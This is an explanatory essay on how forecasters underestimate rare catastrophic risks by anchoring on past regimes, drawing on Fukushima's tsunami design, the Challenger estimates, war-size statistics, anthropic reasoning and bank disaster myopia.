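# Anchoring on past regimes in forecasts of rare, high-impact technology risks

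## What it means to anchor on a past regime

Anchoring on a past regime is a forecasting error in which the forecaster starts from the frequency or pace of past events and adjusts too little for the possibility that future conditions may differ. The error does the most harm with rare, high-impact risks, which are unlikely in any given year but so damaging that even a modest mistake about their probability changes which preparations are sensible. Examples include nuclear accidents, pandemics, financial crises and the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause.

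The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan is a well-documented case. When its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), obtained its permits in the 1960s and early 1970s, Japan had no guideline on the height of tsunami a plant should withstand. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* of December 2011, the designers therefore used the highest level on record, 3.122 m, from a wave that had crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency notes in its 2015 report on the accident that there were no historical records of tsunami flooding at the site and no evidence of earthquakes in the sea directly offshore. The designers treated this lack of data as support for the low figure.

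On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's northeast coast raised a tsunami of about 13 m. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, water stood 1.5 to 5.5 m deep around the first four reactor units and knocked out nearly all electrical power. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

### Regimes, base rates and reference classes

A regime is a period in which the process producing events keeps roughly the same rates and trends. A regime shift is a lasting change in that process, after which the old record is a misleading guide to future events. For example, if a bank that has lent only to people with steady incomes begins lending to anyone who asks, its old default rate is no longer a good estimate of future defaults.

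The process that causes tsunamis off Fukushima was probably much the same as it had been for centuries, but the plant's designers were working from a quiet period. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) points to large tsunamis in the same region in 869 and 1611, both listed in a 1974 catalogue. During a quiet period, it is hard to tell a safe regime from a lucky run in a dangerous one.

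A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. Much of the judgement in using a base rate is in choosing that class. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how widely estimates of failure rates could differ. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, since the full count included the first flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding the faults. NASA officials objected that the comparison did not hold because those rockets had carried no crew. The working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would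 mean one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

A forecaster who starts from a base rate takes the outside view, asking how similar cases have usually turned out before considering what is special about this one. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accurate forecasts in tournaments, tend to begin this way. Their record covers questions that resolve fairly soon, so it is unclear how well the habit works for events that may be decades away or may never have happened.

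### The 1974 experiment and its limits

Anchoring has a narrower meaning in psychology, where it refers to starting from an available number or case and adjusting too little away from it. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group whose number was 10 and 45 per cent in the group whose number was 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. When psychologists later repeated anchoring tasks with factual questions in 36 samples, they found effects stronger than the original ones.

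A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given about the same answer. The 20-point gap between their answers measures the bias, whatever the true percentage is.

In another experiment, closer to forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little. Tversky and Kahneman also report a finding by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel that most people would rather bet on an event with a 50 per cent chance than on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which a tenth of the marbles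 are red. The marble bet is slightly better, at 52 per cent, but people's estimates stay too close to the small chance of success on each draw. In the same way, a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster sounds negligible but adds up to about 33 per cent over the 40 years that a power plant might run.

Anchoring on a past regime is broader than any of this, because the anchor is a history, which carries information. A forecaster should give the wheel's number no weight, but the right weight for fifty years without a disaster is well above zero, and usually nobody knows exactly what it is. A forecast's closeness to the past therefore isn't enough to show whether it is biased or correct.

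### Underreaction and overreaction

Bayes' rule supplies the standard. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability, before the new evidence, that a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

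Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that very large tsunamis have struck a certain coast in the past few thousand years. Geologists then find a layer of sea sand well inland. Suppose the chance of finding such a layer is 60 per cent if large tsunamis have struck and 10 per cent if they have not, since storms also move sand. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40 per cent. An engineer who moves only to 15 per cent underreacts, because the belief changes by less than the evidence warrants, and one who jumps to 80 per cent overreacts.

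The rule also shows when evidence should barely change an estimate. Before the accident, TEPCO surveyed the Fukushima coast for tsunami deposits and found them in the north of the prefecture but not in the south. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist's remark that the plant's site had been a high cliff, so it was unsurprising that there was no record of tsunami damage there. If traces would be missing whether or not large waves had come, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and their absence is no reason to feel reassured.

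Both terms describe how far a forecaster updates, regardless of the starting point. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 1,000 and multiplies the odds by six ends at about 0.6 per cent, and has updated correctly even if 1 in 1,000 was a poor starting point. This makes it harder to diagnose bias from a low final estimate.

### Five routes from the past to a low forecast

The past can hold a forecast down by at least five routes, and they call for different remedies.

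The record may be too short. Fifty years of observation will usually contain no instance of an event that comes once in 500 years, so a person who reasons flawlessly from those fifty years can still be badly wrong, because of missing data rather than psychological bias. The IAEA concludes that, for natural hazards in general, even comprehensive data leave large uncertainties when the period of observation is short.

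Faded memory is a different problem, in which the disaster is on record but people have stopped giving it weight. Economists use the term "disaster myopia" for a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of infrequent shocks, which grows as time passes since the last one. Fresh memories can have the opposite effect, though. Tversky and Kahneman observed that seeing an overturned car by the road temporarily raises a person's estimate of the chance of an accident.

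A forecaster also has to choose how to use a past event as an analogy. The designers at Fukushima treated the Chilean earthquake of 1960 as a distant source of waves, which gave them a wave height of 3.1 m. But that earthquake, of about magnitude 9, occurred at a subduction zone, a boundary where one tectonic plate slides under another, and the trench off Fukushima is also such a boundary. Had the designers treated the earthquake as an example of what these boundaries can produce close to shore, they would have expected a much larger wave. An earthquake of similar size struck Alaska in 1964, but neither event led Japanese seismologists to agree that one that large was possible off their own coast.

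Another problem is slow updating, in which an estimate moves too little or too late after new evidence arrives. This may be partly due to system neglect, the tendency to react to signals without giving enough weight to how reliable they are and how often the system changes. TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate to between 5.4 and 6.1 m using a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002, which still assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the trench directly offshore. A trial calculation in 2008 dropped that assumption and produced an estimate of around 15 m, according to the IAEA. TEPCO regarded the calculation as hypothetical because there was no agreed model of the earthquake source, and in June 2009 it asked the Society to develop one. The Society was still working on this in March 2011. Meanwhile, TEPCO took no interim measures against a wave of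 that height, and the regulator did not ask for any. The response was slow, but it is harder to establish whether the beliefs behind it were equally slow to change, since a company may take a danger seriously and still put off paying for protection.

The last route to anchoring is extrapolating a trend, which misleads even forecasters who fully expect change. They assume the old rate of change will continue, but the rate itself shifts. If a quantity has doubled every two years, the natural forecast is that it will quadruple over the next four. If the doubling time instead falls to six months, the quantity will grow 256-fold.

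### How to tell whether a low probability was wrong

A disaster should follow about one in a hundred well-judged forecasts of 1 per cent, even though the forecaster looks foolish when it happens. The disaster is still some evidence against the forecaster. If a rival had said 10 per cent, the disaster was ten times as probable on the rival's figure, which is a reason to trust the rival somewhat more but is far from proof. A single event can seriously discredit only an extreme claim, such as NASA management's figure for the risk of losing a shuttle. The loss of a shuttle was a thousand times as probable on the engineers' figure.

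The greater difficulty is that people tend to examine forecasts only after something terrible has happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people; Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this habit can distort assessments of skill. They simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Across all cases, the good forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. When they kept only the highest 5 per cent of observations, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35, so judging forecasts only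 after catastrophes can favour forecasters who always predict one.

The Fukushima case is open to the same objection. Nobody holds an inquiry into a plant that was designed from a short record but was never hit by a large wave. The criticism is more than hindsight because evidence was available before the accident, above all the 2008 calculation and the older tsunamis.

A fair test scores every forecast, including the many that no event followed. One common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lerch and colleagues add that it is safe to sort cases by forecast, for instance by collecting every occasion on which someone said 1 per cent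 and counting the events, but that sorting by outcome brings the distortion back. For probability forecasts, suitably weighted scores can also give extremes more weight. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that consist of a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since proposed one.

Judging forecasts of low probabilities takes a great many cases, even with a proper score. Suppose a type of event happens 3 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always says 3 per cent while another always says 1 per cent. The second understates the risk by a factor of three, yet the expected gap between their Brier scores is only 0.0004 per question. More than 1,100 independent questions would have to resolve before that gap reached twice its standard error. No such set exists for catastrophes that can happen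 at most once. The alternative is an experiment in which the researchers build the process themselves, know when it changes and can calculate the correct answer at each step. They can then measure errors directly, but in a setting much simpler than the world.

### Why forecasters begin with the past

For most questions, the past is still the right place to start. Most regimes outlast the period a typical forecast covers, and details of an individual case are less predictive than they seem. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, some subjects rated a student teacher's practice lesson from a written account, while others used the same account to predict the teacher's standing five years later. The two sets of judgements were identical, although one lesson reveals little about a career and the predictions should have been much closer to the average. Starting from a base rate helps prevent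 this overreaction. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the mental shortcuts behind such errors, including anchoring, as "highly economical and usually effective".

A past record can also raise an estimate of danger. NASA's management set aside the history of rocket failures in favour of what it called engineering judgement. Feynman noted the inconsistency, since the same officials appealed to history when citing their run of successful missions. The Onagawa nuclear plant, owned by a different company from Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the source of the 2011 earthquake, was hit by a tsunami of about the same height. In 1968 its engineers had interviewed local people and used the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 to estimate a likely maximum of around 3 m, almost exactly the figure used at Fukushima. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, they then also considered the tsunamis of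 869 and 1611 and set the ground level at 14.8 m, without knowing how high either had reached at the site. In 2011 some water entered a basement through a pump conduit, but the main wave did not reach the plant's facilities and the reactors shut down safely.

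## What a record without disasters can and cannot show

Onagawa's engineers had at least a few past tsunamis to work from. Forecasters often have only a count of years without the disaster. Those years still limit how high the risk can be, but less tightly than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a certain kind of disaster has not happened in 80 years of reliable records, and that its annual probability, p, has stayed the same throughout. The chance of 80 years without a disaster is (1 − p)^80. If p were 10 per cent, that chance would be about 1 in 4,600, so a forecaster can safely rule out that value. The chance would be 45 per cent if p were 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if p were 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as probable at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, which makes it weak evidence for the lower value over the higher one.

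By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of p that would give such a run a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)^80 = 0.05 gives p = 3.7 per cent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/80, or 3.75 per cent. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for harms that never appeared in trials. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing medical trials, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same caution applies to an 80-year historical record if some disasters could have gone unrecorded.

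An annual risk of 3.7 per cent compounds to 31 per cent over ten years. A record of 80 quiet years is therefore consistent with a ten-year risk that high, but also with one close to zero.

### How the prior drives the answer

To get a single number out of that range, a forecaster needs a prior, a view of how probable each value of p was before the record began. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance that the next m years will be quiet after n quiet years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 80 quiet years, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten is therefore 1 − 81/91, or about 11 per cent.

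The seemingly neutral uniform prior implies an even chance of disaster in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which few people would believe about a reactor or a dam. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and it roughly halves the resulting estimate. If an engineer instead had technical grounds for a figure near 1 in 1,000 a year, and held it about as firmly as if it rested on a thousand years of observation, the 80 quiet years would hardly change that figure.

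| Prior | Ten-year risk before any data | Ten-year risk after 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 91% | 11% |
| Jeffreys | 82% | 5.7% |
| Centred on 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.99% | 0.92% |

All three forecasters have updated correctly on the same record, but their answers differ by a factor of 12. A critic who thinks 0.92 per cent is too low therefore has to dispute the engineer's technical grounds.

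### When the record belongs to the old regime

So far p has stayed constant. Now suppose that the risk in the present, calm regime is zero, but that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a permanent shift to a dangerous regime, where the risk is 10 per cent a year, starting in the year of the shift. If the shift comes in year k of the next ten, there are 11 − k dangerous years left. The chance of a shift in that year followed by a disaster within the ten years is:

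0.98^(k − 1) × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9^(11 − k))

For a shift in year 1, this comes to 0.02 × 0.651, or 1.30 per cent. For year 5 it is 0.86 per cent, and for year 10 it is 0.17 per cent, because only one dangerous year remains. The ten terms add up to 7.8 per cent, whereas a forecaster who extended the old rate would have predicted zero.

The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent yearly risk assumed for the dangerous regime, and the calm years contain no information about that risk. If it were 1 per cent, the ten-year figure would be 1.0 per cent, and if it were 50 per cent, the figure would be 17 per cent. Risk models that banks fitted to calm years had the same weakness. The record does provide evidence about the chance of a shift. If no shift has occurred in 80 years, and people would have recognised one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7 per cent a year for that chance,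 provided the chance has been steady.

Under the same assumptions, if nobody would notice the shift, there is an 18 per cent chance after 80 years without a disaster that the dangerous regime has already begun. This possibility raises the risk of a disaster over the next ten years from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

### Why the largest event so far is a poor ceiling

In many fields, "no disasters" means no disasters above a certain size. Smaller events are on record, and planners are tempted to treat the largest as an upper limit, as the designers of Fukushima Daiichi did. This does little harm for a quantity such as human height, because a new record usually exceeds the old one by a few millimetres. Other quantities have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but can be many times larger than anything before them.

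Wars are a well-studied example. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). A follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), gives the results for 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. The wars ranged from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with α of about 1.53 fits well.

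With that exponent, 30 per cent of the wars that reach any given size go on to reach ten times that size. A future war deadlier than the Second World War would have an even chance of being at least 3.7 times as deadly. The formula must fail at some size, since a war cannot kill more people than exist, but the data do not show at what size.

The average of past events is no more reliable a guide than the maximum. When α is below 2, the mean of a power law is infinite, so the average of past events never settles on a value. Clauset imagines a United States where heights follow a power law but the average is still about 1.7 m. In that population, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants did not exist.

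### How long a peace has to last

There have been few large wars since 1945, and many scholars believe the world has entered a more peaceful regime. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. On average, there was a large war every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset built a model in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. It keeps each war's true starting year but draws its size at random from the real sizes. A peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940 appeared in 62 per cent of the simulated histories, and a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939 appeared in about 11 per cent. Clauset estimates that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Even with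 no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In this unchanging model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

This does not show that nothing has changed, because with so few large wars the test would detect only a dramatic shift. Clauset accepts that a smaller one may have happened. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he also stresses that the wait of 100 to 140 years assumes we look only at the size and frequency of wars. Evidence about alliances, trade or nuclear deterrence could settle the matter sooner.

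Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of only its extreme end and found that 1950 was the most likely point of change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. Using the whole distribution gives a test more data. But a change in ordinary wars may not extend to the very largest, and Clauset's fit suggests that different processes may govern wars below about 7,000 deaths.

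Whether war appears to be declining also depends on the unit of measurement. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, measure battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, which suits the question of how likely a random person is to die in a war. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are no smaller.

A forecaster can give weight to both Clauset's estimate of 43 per cent and the possibility of a new regime with a risk of, say, 10 per cent per century. Even odds on the two would put the risk at about a quarter, well above what people who have lived only in the 80 years without a world war might expect.

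### Reactor estimates against experience

Engineers can estimate how often a rare accident will happen without waiting for one. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of failures that could damage a reactor's core, and assign each part a failure rate from operating history. A computer simulation then uses the tree and the rates to calculate a core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full study of this kind. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

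The world has since built up enough reactor-years for a rough check. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima's three damaged reactors count once or separately. That is one event per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. At one per 10,000, which the paper treats as the most cautious engineering figure for the common light-water designs, we would expect about one event.

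The gap is weaker evidence against the estimates than it looks. Fukushima's three meltdowns should count as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all, so the total is three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be 8 to 19 per cent. If it were 1 in 20,000, the chance would be 1 to 4 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against the 1975 figure as a description of the world's reactors, but only weak evidence against 1 in 10,000. Even the case against the 1975 figure is partly unfair, because that study examined American designs and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

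*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) makes a stronger criticism of the method, pointing out that these calculations treat the event that starts an accident as independent of the state of the reactor's protections. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the generators are needed because of a flood that also fills the basement where they stand, both will fail. The tsunami at Fukushima was this kind of event.

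A crude count of old tsunamis would have given a better warning. The two in 869 and 1611 average out to about one every 550 years up to the time of construction, which implies a 7 per cent chance of another during a plant's 40-year life. Nobody knew how high those waves had been at the site. But if only one in ten such waves could have flooded the plant, the annual risk would still have been 1 in 5,500, nearly double the 1 in 10,000 that a cautious engineer might have quoted for all causes combined.

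### Whether survivors see too few catastrophes

A record without disasters may also mislead because some disasters would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people looking back on their own past will see too few catastrophes of the kind that could have prevented their existence. Their examples include asteroid impacts and volcanic super-eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth.

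In the simplest example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a super-eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories contain no eruption, 5 per cent contain an eruption that people survive, and 45 per cent end in extinction. Observers remain only in the 55 per cent of histories without extinction, and 1 in 11 of those includes an eruption. Survivors who trusted their own record would put the probability at about 9 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people can take no reassurance from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

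In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument. He agrees that a record with few catastrophes is weak evidence of safety if we take survival for granted. But he argues that we should not, because survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. He concludes that the two effects cancel out and that the past rate is a fair guide.

An example shows the cancellation. Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and that people again have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Their chance of surviving the period is 55 per cent if the danger is high and 91 per cent if it is low, so survival favours the low figure by a ratio of 1.65. Among survivors, the chance of having seen no eruption is 91 per cent if the danger is high and 99 per cent if it is low, which favours the low figure by a further ratio of only 1.09. The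 product of the two ratios is 1.8. It would also be 1.8 if eruptions harmed nobody, because the chance of seeing none would be 90 per cent if the danger is low and 50 per cent if it is high.

Rose (2024), in a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found the paper persuasive. Trammell, a commenter on the post, worked through a two-year example under two rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and both gave the ordinary Bayesian answer. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that if there are two inhabited planets, the rules give slightly different probabilities for the more dangerous hypothesis, 38.5 per cent and 35.7 per cent. He thought that a real anthropic shadow would probably require an odd choice about which observers to count, and he could not find an argument for that choice in the 2010 paper.

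Thomas's reply looks sound. As Trammell noted, the original worry then applies only to people who set the probability of an unseen event to its past frequency of zero, and who will therefore underestimate it. The same is true of rain in a town where it has never rained, and the remedy in both cases is a sensible prior.

### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's survival as evidence about the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Our species would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural risk is likely to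 be below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

They also allowed for the possibility that a species needs a long time to become capable of studying its past. In their basic model, this loosened the limits by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few lineages that survived long enough to do science would mostly have developed it early, and so would have found a short history. The record would become uninformative only if science almost always took about 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible. In Thomas's view, no correction was needed.

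These limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the 199,920 years before that are no evidence about them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been more than four times their loosest limit. They add that a century ago nuclear weapons might have seemed an extremely implausible danger, and they urge the same caution about biotechnology and artificial general intelligence.

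The old record is still useful where a technology makes a natural hazard worse. If a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity, then by the same calculation modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. A doctor or a historian can examine that claim, for instance by asking how much faster air travel spreads an infection.

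### Longer records, near misses and explicit shifts

A longer record is the best remedy when the process has not changed, as it was at Onagawa. A new technology has no earlier record to consult. Forecasters can borrow the history of similar technologies, but they have to decide which ones are similar enough.

Near misses provide data when accidents are too rare to estimate their rate directly. Suppose that a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the annual risk, about 1 in 330. But suppose operators also logged 20 near misses in that time, and engineers judge that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown. The risk can then be estimated at 0.02 expected meltdowns in 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 50,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long collected data on such events, which it calls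 precursors. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) cites the Commission's reports for 1982–83 and 1992, along with a 1996 Bayesian method for estimating core-damage frequency from precursors.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the weak point, because it usually comes from the same fault trees as the original estimate. The count also omits any threat that has never caused a near miss. Nuclear war has no fault tree, only judgements such as Kennedy's. Taken at face value, a one in three chance of war in a single crisis averages out to about 0.4 per cent a year over 80 years. That risk is far too high to ignore, even though it is well below the 3.7 per cent ceiling from the rule of three.

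A forecaster can at least state their assumptions about a possible regime shift. The engineer whose prior was centred on 1 in 1,000 gave a ten-year risk of 0.92 per cent after 80 quiet years. If the engineer also allows a 2 per cent yearly chance of a shift to a regime with a 10 per cent yearly risk, the ten-year figure rises to about 8.5 per cent. A colleague who puts the yearly chance of a shift at only 0.2 per cent gets about 1.7 per cent. The two now disagree almost entirely about the yearly chance of a shift, and they can look for evidence on it, such as how often comparable systems have changed and whether the pressures that changed them are present here.

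## How the memory of disasters fades

A long record of disasters helps little if people stop consulting it. Economists developed the idea of disaster myopia to explain why banks that survive one crisis so often end up in another. The idea is that people give less and less weight to the risk of a rare shock as the last one recedes.

### How a bank comes to ignore a rare loss

During the 1970s, the large international banks lent heavily to foreign governments and companies. A debt crisis broke out in August 1982. Eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed that their loans to Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia together exceeded their equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. At three of them, the loans were more than twice the equity.

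Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, start their explanation with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. As the years pass, examples come to mind less easily, so the event seems less likely even if the danger hasn't changed. Eventually it seems so unlikely that busy managers treat its probability as zero. This is the threshold heuristic, which Guttentag and Herring see as a way of rationing attention.

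A bank that treats the chance of a shock as zero has no reason to hold reserves against it or to limit the loans that the shock would threaten. Its exposure therefore grows throughout the calm period, so the shock does more damage the later it comes.

Experience does little to correct the mistake, because a bank can ignore the risk of a rare shock for decades and survive. Competition can make matters worse. Suppose a foreign government has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. The expected loss is 2 per cent of the loan a year. A prudent bank adds 2 percentage points to its interest rate to cover this, while a rival adds nothing and takes the business. The rival has a two in three chance of getting through the next ten years without a default. By then the prudent bank may have left the market or copied its rival.

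Guttentag and Herring list several conditions that make banks less willing to study such dangers. Bankers may believe that they can get out quickly if trouble starts, or that the government will rescue them. Managers paid on this year's profits may also expect to have changed jobs before the loss arrives. But an expected rescue or a badly designed bonus would encourage too much risk even among bankers who judged the danger correctly, so it is hard to tell from a bank's behaviour what its managers believed.

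### The calm decade before 2007

Haldane (2009), then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, applied the idea to the financial crisis that began in 2007 in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. He focused on October 1998 to June 2007, when the banks' balance sheets more than tripled and many of their risk models relied on data from those same calm years.

In long-run British data, the standard deviation of GDP growth, a measure of how widely it varies, was four times higher than in the calm decade. The standard deviation was five times higher for unemployment, seven times higher for inflation and 12 times higher for earnings.

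Regulators required banks to simulate a slump of a severity seen only once in 25 years. In 2007, the largest fall in GDP in the previous 25 years was 1.4 per cent. Over the full historical record, the average once-in-25-years slump was a fall of 3.8 per cent. A bank that relied on the recent figure would have prepared for a recession less than half as deep as that average.

The errors were larger for more extreme events. Haldane considered a firm that sold insurance against falling share prices in mid-2007 and set its prices using the calm decade. If the long-run record was the better guide, the firm would have charged about 45 per cent too little for cover against any fall, and nearly 90 per cent too little for cover that paid out only if share prices more than halved.

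Haldane made this comparison after the crash, and some of his data go back to the 17th century. A banker in 2007 could reasonably have argued that the share prices of 1720 belonged to a different regime. It is also unclear how much of the error was due to forgetting. Risk models needed large amounts of detailed data, which new technology supplied, so a modeller could leave out older crises without having forgotten them.

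Haldane heard a simpler explanation from bankers. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the financial regulator invited firms to discuss their stress tests, in which a bank calculates how it would fare in a crisis. The tests were very mild, and the officials asked why. By Haldane's account, the other bankers looked at their shoes when one of them replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. The banker said that in a shock that bad, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

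This is one person's recollection of one meeting, but it describes the same pay and rescue incentives that Guttentag and Herring listed in 1986. If the banker was right, better memory of past disasters would have changed little.

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested for disaster myopia using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They compared each bank's liquid assets, which it could sell quickly, with its long-term liabilities. On this measure, risk-taking increased from the middle of the decade until 2007 and then fell, which they interpret as evidence of disaster myopia. The same pattern would appear if bankers saw the danger but expected somebody else to pay for it, so this measure of banks' behavior cannot establish whether bankers underestimated the risk.

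### Why the bias is hard to prove

Guttentag and Herring had already conceded that disaster myopia cannot be strictly proven, because nobody knows the true probability of a debt crisis, even after one has happened, and so nobody can show that the banks' estimates were too low. They compare it to diseases that doctors could recognise by their symptoms long before anyone found the cause. One symptom of disaster myopia is that a bank has never gathered figures on how much it stands to lose, which suggests that its managers have not thought about the danger.

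They also admit in a footnote that a person who follows Bayes' rule would lower the estimate during a long calm. Under the uniform prior, the chance of a shock in the next year falls from 8.3 per cent after 10 quiet years to 1.9 per cent after 50, but never reaches zero. A manager who rounds it down to zero can therefore still make a serious mistake when the possible loss is large. But the decline itself is not a sign of bias, and giving old defaults less weight is correct if the regime has changed since.

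To detect fading memory, researchers need a danger that stays about the same and is well recorded. Guttentag and Herring use the example of a flood plain. Its landscape and climate may be stable for centuries, so a long record can give a good estimate of the risk, even for floods that come once in 25 years. If people there react strongly to each flood and then lose interest, a change in the danger is unlikely to be the reason.

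### Flood insurance after a flood

American home insurance does not cover floods. Homeowners who want flood cover have to buy a separate policy each year from a federal programme, which does not raise a home's premium after a flood. Sales of these policies therefore roughly measure how likely people think a flood is.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) combined records of the programme's flood insurance policies with data on 643 floods that the president had declared disasters between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person in a flooded community rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its earlier level a year later. It then declined steadily, and nine years after the flood the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again.

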